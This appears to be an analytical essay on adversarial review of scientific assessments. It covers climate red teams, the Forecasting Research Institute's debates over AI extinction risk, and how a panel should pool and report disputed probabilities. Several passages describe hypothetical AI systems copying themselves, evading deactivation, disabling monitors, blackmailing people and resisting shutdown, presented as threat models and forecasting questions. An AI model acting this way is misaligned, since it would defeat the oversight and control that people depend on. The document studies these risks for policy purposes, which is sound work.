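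In April 2017 the physicist Steven Koonin, a former official in Obama's energy department, proposed a more adversarial process in the Wall Street Journal. A red team would write a critique of a major climate assessment, a blue team would answer it, and they would continue until neither had much to add. A commission would moderate and then hold public hearings on the remaining disagreements. He pointed out that red teams were already normal in intelligence and spacecraft design. Scott Pruitt, who ran the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), liked the idea, but the White House stopped it.

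Many climate scientists objected that peer review already did this job, and that two equal teams would make a lopsided scientific debate look even. The first objection is weak, as the glacier date shows. The second is stronger, but a moderator could largely address it by publishing how the experts split on each claim. Koonin's design also made no provision for critics who thought the assessment was too mild.

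In 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, set up a narrower effort, the Climate Working Group. He picked its five scientists shortly after the White House had dismissed more than 400 people working on the next national climate assessment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration's climate skepticism effort violated federal law, judge rules* (2026). Koonin was one of them, along with John Christy, Judith Curry, Ross McKitrick and Roy Spencer, all known for thinking that mainstream assessments exaggerate. The report they published in July mostly disputed what is called severity here, arguing that warming from carbon dioxide would probably do less economic damage than people commonly believed.

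The group said that Wright had guaranteed its independence and that it had never claimed to cover the whole subject. Its members accepted that greenhouse gases warm the planet, but said they had deliberately chosen topics that recent assessments had played down or left out. The department invited public comments on the report. This is a reasonable way for a red team to work, since a critique doesn't have to repeat everything the original got right. But decision-makers need to hear the response to a critique before acting on it. The EPA cited the report as soon as it came out, in a proposal to repeal its own 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare.

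The blue team had to organise itself, and on 2 September more than 85 scientists, led by Andrew Dessler and Robert Kopp, published a reply of over 400 pages that went through the report chapter by chapter. They accused the group of citing selectively and misrepresenting published research. For example, the group had emphasised that American tide gauges showed no obvious acceleration in sea-level rise, although the global record shows acceleration. Zeke Hausfather, whose study had found that older climate models predicted temperature well, complained that the group had used one figure from the study's supplement to make the models look bad. Wright dissolved the group within days, before it had answered the comments.

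Later that month, the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine concluded in a self-funded assessment that the 2009 finding had been accurate and that the evidence for it had since grown stronger. They reviewed the evidence since 2009 and did not try to answer the working group claim by claim. The group had drawn a great deal of scrutiny but had not persuaded the main scientific bodies to lower their estimates. It also did not test Koonin's proposal, because it had no moderator, official blue team or second round.

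### Two panels under one law

The Environmental Defense Fund and Union of Concerned Scientists (2025) sued in August over how the department had convened the group. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, under which the Lewis panel had been set up, requires groups that advise the government to have balanced membership and open meetings. According to E&E News' *Judge orders DOE to release records on climate working group*, the government eventually stopped contesting the claim, and Judge William Young ordered it to hand over the group's records.

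In January 2026 Young ruled that the department had broken the law. Lisa Friedman of the New York Times reported that the department did not dispute that it had failed to hold open meetings and to include a balance of viewpoints. The ruling concerned how the department had formed and run the group and did not settle who was right about sea level. In February the EPA repealed its finding anyway, relying on legal arguments about its powers.

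The panels of 1978 and 2025 both consisted of qualified people reviewing someone else's assessment, but the 1978 panel had members on opposing sides. Von Hippel and Loewenstein had to agree on a text, so each had a colleague ready to challenge arguments that suited his side. The five climate critics, who played down the danger, had no member who thought it was as great as the IPCC did. Team B had the same problem when it inflated the Soviet threat, since none of its members thought the threat was smaller than the CIA did. An energy secretary with the opposite politics could have picked five scientists who think the IPCC underestimates melting ice, and they would have found some real evidence for that too.

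## What happened when people who disagree about AI risk tried to settle it?

Since 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute has brought together people whose estimates of AI risk differ enormously and asked them to work out why. It ran a large tournament, then a smaller adversarial collaboration, and it now surveys a standing panel of experts. Months of argument barely changed anyone's estimate of extinction risk but showed fairly precisely what the two sides disagree about.

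### The persuasion tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast the risk of catastrophes from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other causes. In the first of four stages they worked alone. They then worked in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, and after that in mixed teams. In the last stage they read another team's arguments and could revise their forecasts.

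The institute rewarded accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. The second reward was clever, because a prize for persuasion alone would also have gone to people who talked others into mistakes. But nobody in 2022 could check forecasts about 2100, so the institute could measure accuracy directly only on the near-term questions.

The AI experts and the superforecasters did little to persuade each other. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that the experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, while the superforecasters' was 0.38%. For a catastrophe short of extinction, the medians were 12% and 2.13%. The superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe at 4%, almost twice their figure for one from AI, according to the *Summary of posts on XPT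 forecasts on AI risk and timelines*.

Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never heard the best case for worrying about AI. Others thought the experts had spent too long among people who agreed with them. The institute designed its next project partly to test these suspicions.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worriers

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with 22 people. Rosenberg and colleagues picked 11 sceptics from the tournament, nine superforecasters and two experts. All had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% and had impressed the organisers or other participants with their reasoning. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the organisers expected them to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended some of them.

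Participants debated on an online forum for eight weeks. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with someone from the other side, in which both had to summarise the other's view. The institute paid them by the hour. The median sceptic worked 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. The sceptics had extra reading on the case for concern, and most attended question sessions with AI risk experts. The concerned group had no equivalent programme, so if exposure to arguments were enough to change minds, the sceptics should have changed their views more than the concerned group did.

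They hardly moved at all. The concerned group's median fell by a fifth:

| Question | Sceptics' median | Concerned median |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills over 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI surpasses people at over 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
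| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates of the risk, and none raised theirs. Three of the six cited the policy response to AI. GPT-4 had come out that March, and governments and the public were starting to take the risk seriously, so events outside the project probably account for about half of these changes. At the end, the most worried sceptic put the risk at 2%, slightly below the 2.4% given by the least worried member of the concerned group.

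The definition of an existential catastrophe was very strict. Humanity had to go extinct, or collapse to under a million people or a tiny economy for at least a million years. A permanent AI takeover that left a few billion people alive and prosperous would not count, although an AI panel would certainly call it a loss of control. One concerned participant lowered their estimate for this reason, after coming to think a takeover without extinction was more likely. The strict definition explains part of the gap between the two sides. They were much closer on the chance of AI killing 60% of humanity, though their estimates of 1% and 32% were still very far apart.

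Misunderstanding does not explain much of the remaining disagreement. In a final survey, each side summarised the other's arguments well, and both described the sceptical case as a long chain of unlikely steps ending in the very hard task of killing everyone. However, a reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* noticed that the sceptics' summary left out the concerned group's first argument, that survival also needs many things to go right.

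### Why the best crux explained so little

The participants and organisers collected about 250 ideas for cruxes, most of them questions that would resolve by 2030. The institute turned the best into forecasting questions. For each one, participants estimated how likely a "yes" was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if the answer were yes.

The question expected to bring the two sides closest together was whether METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation "in the wild". The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance and the median sceptic 1%.

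Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its value with two participants whom they call Yael and Blake. Yael, from the concerned group, put the risk of existential catastrophe at 22.9%. She would raise it to 30.5% if METR found these abilities and lower it to 19.4% if not. Blake, a sceptic, was at 0.20% and would barely change either way. So a "yes" would widen the gap between them from 22.7 points to about 30, and a "no" would narrow it to about 19. Yael thought a "yes" 31.5% likely and Blake 15%. With a compromise probability of 22%, the expected gap is

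0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6 points

The best crux would therefore close about one point of the 22.7-point gap. Rosenberg and colleagues measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale and estimate that the crux would close about 5% of it.

This sounds like a failure to find good questions, but there is a mathematical reason to expect a small number. A consistent forecaster's present estimate is already the average of their possible future estimates. For Yael,

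0.315 × 30.5% + 0.685 × 19.4% ≈ 22.9%

which is where she started. If her 31.5% is used to weight the two results, the expected gap doesn't shrink at all. It shrinks in the calculation above only because Blake thinks a "yes" less likely than she does. Two people who agree about how likely a piece of evidence is, and of whom only one would react to it, can't expect it to bring them together on average. The actual answer could still move Yael by several points.

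Other cruxes would drive the groups further apart. Each side looked to people like themselves for evidence. The concerned participants would worry much less if at least three of five named AI safety researchers halved their risk estimates, but the median sceptic would ignore this. The sceptics' most informative question was whether superforecasters would become more worried.

Several popular topics were nearly useless. Neither faster American economic growth by 2030 nor a law requiring tests before an AI system's release would change the median participant's estimate on either side. Explosive world growth, of more than 15% in a year before 2070, mattered more, but ten participants thought it would be a sign of higher risk, eight of lower risk, and four of neither. The optimists reasoned that an AI system so useful to the economy must be fairly controllable.

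These conditional estimates are also unstable. The organisers asked what participants would think if AI caused two disasters by 2030, the second much larger than the first. After about ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant put the risk of existential catastrophe in that case at 37%. When asked again and given about an hour, the median was 17%, below the group's starting estimate. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. Participants could also be wrong about what would change their estimates. Concerned participants often expected particular policies to make little difference, but some lowered their estimates when policymakers began paying attention.

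### Where the two sides differed

Both groups expected very capable AI this century, and they gave fairly similar odds of severe harm (extinction, the loss of half the population or a collapse in well-being) within a thousand years. They disagreed about when the harm would come. The concerned group put the chance of severe harm before 2100 at 35%, while the sceptics put it at 7.6% but thought much of the danger would come later.

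The sceptics expected a long delay because they thought some important tasks would still need people even after AI could do 95% of them, robots would lag behind software, and companies would take years to adopt new systems. Many also doubted that an AI system would develop goals that required killing people, since most possible goals do not. The concerned group replied that almost any ambitious goal gives a system reasons to gather resources and resist being switched off. They also thought it could act without robots by paying or blackmailing people.

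These arguments stemmed from a disagreement about who had the burden of proof. The sceptics started from the fact that humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years and that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to other large mammals when a more intelligent species arrived. Each side therefore asked the other for extraordinary evidence. The sceptics distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps and wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems, but the concerned group thought history was a poor guide to something unprecedented.

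Rosenberg and colleagues call this a difference in worldview, but it may be narrower. In the comments on the institute's summary, one reader objected that nobody had checked whether the concerned participants also trusted long theoretical arguments on other subjects. If they trusted them only about AI, it could be special pleading. Another reader thought these participants had to rely on theory, because anyone who predicts a break with the past needs a theory to explain why it will happen. The study covered only one topic, so it can't separate these explanations.

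The dispute also mattered less for policy than the medians suggest. One sceptic wrote that the response should be the same whether the chance of AI killing 60% of humanity was 1% or 25%, because both were far too high.

### Why so few people changed their minds

Different starting assumptions are the most natural explanation for the lasting disagreement. Eight weeks of discussion gave participants few new facts about AI, and people who start from very different assumptions can reasonably remain far apart after hearing the same argument. Both sides preferred evidence from their own allies, which fits this explanation but would also fit group loyalty alone. Rosenberg and colleagues leave that possibility open.

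Incentives were weak too. Participants were paid by the hour, which rewards time spent, and they will never receive a score for their forecasts about 2100. An AI safety researcher who decided that the risk was negligible might have to rethink their career, while a superforecaster who moved from 0.1% to 2% would lose very little. The sceptics' refusal to move is somewhat more informative because they had less to lose by moving. But this is an argument about motives, and forecasters known for caution also have a reputation to protect.

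Participants had little time for a question of this size, and the concerned group spent less than half as long on it as the sceptics. Still, 80 hours is far more than any reviewer of an AI assessment is likely to spend on one sentence. If that much effort moved the median sceptic by 0.02 of a percentage point, a few extra weeks would probably not have produced agreement.

The choice of participants is probably the biggest obstacle to generalising from these projects. The organisers chose people who disagreed strongly and could defend their positions, and they left out people whose estimates fell between 1% and 10%, who may be the easiest to move. The tournament had a milder version of this problem. About 42% of its experts had attended meetings of the effective altruism movement, which takes AI risk very seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Neither project shows how a typical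 panel of AI researchers would respond to the same process.

The debate therefore did not produce an agreed number, but it was much better at showing where the two sides disagreed. It showed that the sceptics did not expect AI to stay weak, although an outsider could easily have thought so. A government could also learn that evidence of self-copying models would alarm both sides, while another year of strong economic growth would barely change their views. Kahneman found that losers explain away an agreed test once they know the result, so it helps that these participants wrote down in advance how they would react.

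### What has resolved since

Most of the cruxes stay open until 2030, but at least one now appears to have been answered. This crux was whether AI would supply the key parts of a solution to the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved Hilbert problem or an unsolved Millennium Prize problem. Mathematicians used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is both a Hilbert problem and a Millennium Prize problem, in November 2026. The median sceptic had given "yes" a 20% chance and the median concerned participant 10%, so the answer favours the sceptics' forecast by 2 to 1.

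By the groups' own conditional estimates, whether AI solves one of the most famous problems in mathematics should make very little difference to the larger dispute. The median concerned participant put the risk at 20% if AI solved such a problem and about 24% if it didn't. The sceptics' figures were 0.12% and 0.10%.

A second question, whether an AI system would forecast better than a team of ten superforecasters by 2030, is close to an answer. The concerned group put the probability at 33% and the sceptics put it at 19%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems have probably caught up with superforecasters on the institute's own test. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven analyses, is more cautious and notes that professional forecasters still lead individual AI systems on another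 leaderboard. Parity would not be enough for a "yes", because the AI must be more accurate than the team.

The METR question apparently remains open, and its wording could make it hard to settle. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the study asked what "evading deactivation" involved. A system might only have to start new copies of itself when someone shuts one down, or it might have to break into secure computing clusters, which is much harder. If METR reports the first ability but not the second, both camps could claim to have been right.

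By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's near-term questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate overall. But both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Language models did much better than either group had expected on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The superforecasters had expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and the experts in 2030, but AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

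On average, the superforecasters had given a probability of 9.7% to the AI results that occurred, and the experts had given 24.6%, according to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*. For a typical question, this favours the experts by about 2.5 to 1. But the same rapid progress in language models settled most of the questions, so they were not independent and their ratios can't simply be multiplied.

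The institute found no clear relationship between forecasters' short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk, so governments cannot choose among those estimates by following the most accurate forecasters. The experts' better record on AI progress is a reason to trust them more about how soon powerful systems will arrive. It is a much weaker reason to trust them about whether those systems will be dangerous, which was the larger part of the dispute.

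### Surveys and the continuing panel

Much larger surveys have also found a wide spread. Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, but the averages were roughly three times as high because a minority gave very large numbers. Other respondents were asked about the same outcome caused by human inability to control AI, and their median was 10%. The two medians can't both be right, because an outcome can't be more likely to happen from one particular cause than from any cause. A 2022 survey in the same series, which had a response rate of only 17%, found the same two medians.

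Members of the public are even more sensitive to wording. In research connected with the 2022 tournament, their median estimate of the chance of human extinction fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million when researchers phrased the question differently. Governments can learn very little from small probabilities estimated by people who rarely think in them.

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is a better source on how opinion changes, because it surveys the same people repeatedly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), its first full report, covers 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists and people from industry and policy institutes. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. According to comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected the wording of its first report after outside criticism, because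 it had presented a forecast of what other panellists would say as the experts' own probability.

In spring 2026 the panel again rated how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale where electricity is level 8. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of people who had also answered the previous summer. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between them halved in nine months. The superforecasters now expect some things sooner than the experts do. Their median date for an AI model that succeeds 80% of the time on software tasks that take an expert eight hours is 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts.

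Views converged more here than in the debates, while AI was improving quickly and nobody was assigned to persuade anyone. The comparison is loose, because the people were different and the question was easier. But the result fits what the sceptics said in 2023, which was that they would respond more to demonstrations than to arguments.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) summarises the newest results on risk, from a survey in May and June 2026. Superforecasters gave a 70% chance, and experts a 62% chance, that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. Evidently, people who think extinction is very unlikely can still expect serious accidents.

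The panel also estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and this time the institute specified how fast AI would advance:

| Experts' median chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress to 2030 is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If progress to 2030 is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow case, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and in the rapid case it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work. The same experts' estimate for 2100 is five times higher in the rapid case. Two experts who say 2% and 10% may therefore agree about how dangerous a given technology is and differ only about how soon it will arrive. Part of the remaining disagreement among forecasters is about whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into acting before a larger one could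 kill a tenth of humanity.

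## How should a report state a severe risk whose probability is in dispute?

At the end of the 2023 adversarial collaboration, the median concerned participant put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.12%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Imagine an international panel that is evenly split between two camps with these same numbers for a permanent loss of control over AI systems. The members have finished arguing and now have to decide what to print. They have at least seven options:

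| Option | What the panel could print | What a government still would not know |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | Nothing | Whether the panel considered the risk |
| Scenario without a probability | A story of how people could lose control | How much to spend on preventing it |
| One pooled number | "About 10%" or "about 2%" | That no member believes it |
| Range | "Between 0.1% and 20%" | Where in the range most members are |
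| Every member's estimate | A chart with one dot per member | Why the members differ |
| Rival positions | Two statements with reasons | How many members hold each position |
| Conditional statements | "25% if systems can evade shutdown, 12% if not" | How likely the condition is |

Leaving the risk out is the worst of these options, because readers tend to take an omission as reassurance. When the IPCC left rapid ice flow out of its 2007 sea-level projections, its highest figure fell even though scientists had become less sure of the worst case. A scenario is better because engineers and emergency planners can test their plans against it, but it gives a finance ministry no numbers to calculate with. The other options all involve numbers, and they can be combined.

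### One number from two camps

The simplest way to pool two probabilities is to take their plain average:

(20% + 0.12%) / 2 ≈ 10%

Many forecasters prefer the geometric mean of the odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, so 20% becomes 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25, and 0.12% becomes about 0.0012. To pool them, multiply the odds, take the square root and convert the result back to a probability:

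√(0.25 × 0.0012) ≈ 0.0173, and 0.0173 / 1.0173 ≈ 1.7%

The choice between these rules can decide a policy even if no member changes their mind about AI. If a safeguard costs $10 billion and would halve the risk of a $1 trillion loss, it is worth buying when the risk is above 2%. At 10% it saves $50 billion on average, but at 1.7% it saves $8.5 billion, which is less than it costs.

Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, defend the plain average as a fair procedure. The pooled probability of an event depends only on what members think about that event, so a chair cannot shift it by adding other questions to the agenda. The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues on grounds of accuracy that the average is the correct probability to hold if one camp is roughly right, the other adds nothing useful, and you cannot tell which is which.

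The essay also shows that the geometric rule can give probabilities that don't add up to 100%. Three experts consider three outcomes, exactly one of which must happen. Each expert gives 50% to a different outcome and 25% to each of the other two. Pooling the odds for each outcome separately gives each one 32.5%, for a total of 97.5%. Dietrich and List avoid this by rescaling the results to total 100%, but then the figure for one outcome depends on how many others the panel lists.

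The main argument for the geometric rule is that it gives the same result whether the panel combines its estimates before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose a test gives a result that is four times as likely if people will lose control as if they won't. The concerned camp should move from 20% to 50%, and the sceptics from 0.12% to about 0.5%. The ordinary average of the new figures is 25%, but averaging first and then updating the resulting 10% gives 31%. The geometric rule gives 6.5% in either order. Dietrich and List call this property external Bayesianity, and point out that without it, somebody could influence the result by choosing when to reveal a piece of evidence.

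Geometric pooling is recommended when members share their information and differ only in how they interpret it, which fits a panel after long debate. When members have separate private evidence, their probabilities should reinforce each other. For example, if several experts independently raise a low initial estimate to 90%, the group's estimate should be above 90%.

The geometric rule was also more accurate than the plain average in a 2014 study by Ville Satopää and colleagues, which covered 69 geopolitical questions answered by about 1,300 forecasters. But those forecasters were not divided into two camps with incompatible views of how the world changes. The rule is also very sensitive to extreme answers. If the sceptics had said one in a million, the average would still be 10%, but the geometric figure would fall from 1.7% to 0.05%.

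The combined estimate depends as much on who sits on the panel as on the formula. With 30 sceptics and 10 concerned members, the average falls to about 5% and the geometric mean to about 0.5%. A government could therefore change the world's official risk estimate by nominating different people.

If a ministry needs one number for a spending decision, the plain average is probably the better choice here, because expected losses rise in proportion to probability and one camp may well be roughly right. The panel should decide how to combine the estimates before seeing them, and should publish the result only alongside the two original figures.

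The report should also publish the members' evidence, since pooling opinions can lose some of the evidence behind them. Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Geometric Pooling*, imagine two people who study the same coin. One sees 70 heads in 100 tosses and the other sees 30 in a different 100. If they pool their views of the coin's bias geometrically, they end up with the view they would have formed from seeing 50 heads in 100 tosses, although together they have seen 200. They would do better to share their results.

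### Weighting experts by their answers to test questions

Both rules can give some experts more weight than others. The risk analyst Roger Cooke developed the classical model, which sets the weights by testing the experts. Experts answer the questions of interest along with test questions from their own field, for which the organisers have measured answers. For each quantity, they give a middle estimate, a low value they think has a 5% chance of being too high, and a high value they think has a 5% chance of being too low.

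Hanea and Nane explain in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model* that two scores determine an expert's weight. One measures calibration, and the other measures how informative the answers are, which stops experts from doing well by giving enormous ranges. Over 20 test questions, about 18 true answers should fall between an expert's low and high values. If only nine do, the expert gets almost no weight, because a well-calibrated person would do that badly less than one time in a million.

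Colson and Cooke, in *Expert Elicitation*, report that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 studies were statistically accurate. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, they found that weighting experts by their performance on test questions beat weighting them equally in all but one of those studies. That comparison was biased toward performance weighting because it used the same test questions to set the weights and to judge them. When the researchers held some test questions back, performance weighting still did better in 26 of the 33 studies.

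The 2019 ice-sheet survey used this method. The organisers asked experts separately about snow accumulation, meltwater run-off and ice discharge for Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica, according to *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks*. Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2019) then combined the answers in *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*. With 5 °C of warming, the median contribution to sea level by 2100 was 51 cm, but the experts' combined judgment left a 5% chance of more than 178 cm, which a planner who saw only the median would have missed.

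An AI panel would struggle to find good test questions. Glaciologists can test each other on ice losses that satellites have measured, but nobody has measured how often advanced AI systems escape control. The panel could use unpublished results from company tests, such as the share of runs in which a model disabled its monitor. Experts' answers would show who understands present systems, but might not show who is right about systems in 2050. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' short-term accuracy had no clear relationship with their estimates of long-term risk. Cooke's weights therefore suit a panel's near-term forecasts much better than its estimate of the probability of losing control of AI.

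### Splitting the risk into steps

A panel can also ask about the parts of the risk, such as the three that Bengio and colleagues consider necessary for losing control: capability, propensity and a deployment that provides the opportunity. Suppose a member gives capability by 2050 a 70% chance, propensity 20% if the capability exists, and opportunity 30%. The risk seems to be

0.7 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 4.2%

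This is too low if the member forgot that the steps have common causes. Perhaps there is an even chance that the AI industry will be careless or careful. In a careless industry, propensity is 38% and opportunity 55%, and in a careful one they are 2% and 5%. These average out at the member's 20% and 30%. But harmful systems would nearly all come from the careless industry, where opportunities are also common. Given a harmful system, the chance of an opportunity is therefore about 53%, and the risk is

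0.7 × 0.2 × 0.525 ≈ 7.4%

Estimates of ice loss have the same problem on a smaller scale. When Bamber and colleagues allowed for links between the processes, their estimates rose by roughly 15%.

A chain can also understate the risk by leaving out other routes to the same outcome. Bengio and colleagues set aside "passive" loss of control, in which people gradually hand over so many decisions that they can no longer take them back. Almost any outcome also looks unlikely if an analyst divides it into enough steps. For example, ten steps at 80% each multiply to 11%.

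Other mistakes make the estimate too high. The three steps above leave out people's attempts to regain control, although the definition requires those attempts to fail or to be extremely costly. If they would succeed half the time, the risk halves. An analyst who lists 20 independent routes to disaster, and gives each a 1% chance because zero seems reckless, gets a total of 18%. Members should therefore also estimate the whole risk directly and explain any large difference between the two estimates.

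Conditional statements allow a similar check. A member's conditional estimates, weighted by the probability of each condition, should average to their overall estimate, as Yael's did in the adversarial collaboration. If a panel published only the conditional estimates, it would repeat the Rumsfeld Commission's mistake, because readers could assume any probability they liked for the condition.

### Defining the harm

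Part of a dispute about likelihood may come from different definitions of catastrophe. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's results mostly agreed with the concerned group's probabilities, but thought extinction about five times less likely than an extremely bad outcome of some kind. Two panel members with those views could answer 10% and 2% to the same question about "catastrophe" if only the second took the word to mean extinction. The panel would then wrongly record a fivefold disagreement about likelihood.

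A report should define each outcome by harm that an outsider could observe, such as a number of deaths within a stated period. The institute did this for its wider question about severe harm, which defined a collapse in well-being as an average reported score below 4 out of 10. Its definition of an existential catastrophe was less practical, because nobody could verify a collapse that lasts a million years.

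For loss of control, a panel could ask three questions. Will an AI system keep running for 30 days while its operators try to stop it? Will such an event kill more than a million people within a year? Will people still be unable to shut the systems down ten years later, whether or not anyone has died? The third question covers a takeover that kills no one, which a death count would miss. The panel should give a separate probability for each question and leave governments to compare a million deaths with a permanent loss of power.

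### Using a range to make a decision

A range of 0.1% to 20% could describe a panel split into two opposed camps, or one with 38 members near 1% and two outliers. A chart of every estimate would show which. Naming the member behind each estimate would let readers check that member's record later, but members may soften their estimates to please an employer or the government that nominated them. The panel could instead publish the estimates under a permanent code number for each member, so that anyone could score them without knowing whose they were.

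A wide range also doesn't show how much the experts know. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) describes a die with one side showing a star, two blank sides and three hidden ones. The chance of rolling a star is at least one in six and at most four in six. Lohn calls the lower figure belief, the higher one plausibility, and the gap between them ignorance. Two camps could both assign catastrophe a belief of 0.05% and still estimate its probability at 0.1% and 25%, because the camp with the lower estimate thinks it has much more evidence against catastrophe.

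Lohn recommends also asking experts how strong the evidence is for the outcome and how strong it is against it. The answers would be useful, but they can't replace probabilities, because the result of combining them still depends on how the remainder is treated. If two experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe, their combined belief is 32% when the remainder is ignorance, and only 3% or 4% when it is evidence against catastrophe.

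*The IPCC Uncertainty Framework* explains a proposal by the philosophers Richard Bradley, Casey Helgeson and Brian Hill for connecting probability ranges with the IPCC's confidence levels. Report authors collect the probability estimates they take seriously and sort them by plausibility. The most plausible estimates give a narrow range with medium confidence, and adding less plausible ones gives a wider range with high confidence. Under a decision model that Hill developed earlier, decision-makers should require more confidence, and so use a wider range, when the stakes are higher.

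An AI panel might, for example, give a risk of 1% to 10% with medium confidence and 0.1% to 20% with high confidence. A safeguard that costs $75 billion and halves the risk of a $1 trillion loss is worth buying if the risk is above 15%. The whole narrow range is below that threshold, so ministers who rely on it would not buy the safeguard. If they think the stakes require high confidence, they would use the wide range, which extends above 15%, and would buy the safeguard if they wanted to guard against the worst case. At 20% the safeguard would save $100 billion on average, but at 0.1% it would save only $0.5 billion, so the government must still decide how cautious to be.

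Harris argues in *The IPCC Uncertainty Framework* that the IPCC could not apply this coherently. Most published estimates of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide use only part of the evidence, so they don't represent anyone's complete opinion, and sorting them would produce arbitrary ranges. The IPCC could start from complete opinions instead, but it would have to construct them first, and Harris knows of no principled way to rank them.

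The first objection is weaker for AI, since an expert who says 20% is usually giving an overall opinion. The second is stronger, because the two camps cannot agree on how to rank the opinions by plausibility. A panel could avoid the ranking by printing two ranges, one covering the middle half of its members' estimates and the other covering all of them. Ministers could then use the wider range for the largest decisions, but it measures disagreement on the panel, and every member could be wrong in the same direction.

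### The danger of false authority

The most serious objection to publishing a probability is that any number from an official panel will seem more certain than it is. Newspapers will quote it without the qualifications, and later reports will cite it as a finding. This happened to some extent with the summary of the 1975 reactor study. Someone who thinks nobody can estimate the chance of losing control of AI has good reason to oppose publishing a figure.

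But if a report uses only words, readers supply their own numbers. Vague words can hide a disagreement even from the people who approved them, as Sherman Kent found with "serious possibility". A vague phrase has the panel's authority too, and nobody can show that it was wrong.

Leaving out the pooled figure removes much of the danger. A journalist can turn "about 10%" into a headline without mentioning the dispute, but it is hard to quote "from 0.05% to 30%" without revealing that the experts disagree. With invented figures, a panel of 40 could print a paragraph like this:

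> The panel considered whether, by the end of 2050, AI systems will escape their operators' control for at least a year, despite attempts to stop them, and kill more than a million people. The evidence is limited and agreement is low. All 40 members gave a probability, assuming that governments keep their present policies, and the estimates range from 0.05% to 30%. Eighteen members are below 1%, with a median of 0.4%. Fifteen are above 10%, with a median of 17%, and seven are in between. The panel gives no combined figure because it would depend heavily on the formula used to combine the estimates. Both larger groups expect AI systems to gain the necessary capabilities. They disagree about whether training will produce systems inclined to use those capabilities against people, and each group gives its reasons below. The lower group sees a 10% chance, and the higher group a 40% chance, that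 by the end of 2028 independent testers will find a leading system able to copy itself to outside computers and evade removal for a month. The two medians would become 2% and 25% if testers find such a system, and 0.2% and 12% if they do not. The annex lists every estimate by code number, along with the systems tested and their test dates. The panel will publish the scores of the 2028 forecasts in 2029.

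## How should an adversarial review of an AI assessment be organised?

The United Nations (UN) panel could organise an adversarial review without asking governments for permission. Governments couldn't agree on the panel's working methods and left them out of the resolution that created it, so the co-chairs and vice-chairs have to write the rules themselves, according to Oweke in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Oweke represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI. The United Nations says the panel may also form working groups and consult outside experts informally, so a review team could be a working group that includes some outsiders.

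### Choosing the judgments and the reviewers

A team could not properly challenge every claim in an annual report, but it could probably manage five. A judgment is worth reviewing if a different answer would change what a government does and panel members privately disagree about it. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, a 2025 position paper, observes that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks, so most of the five would probably concern them. The panel should draw at least one of the five by lot from the undisputed judgments, because an error that every member shares causes no disagreement.

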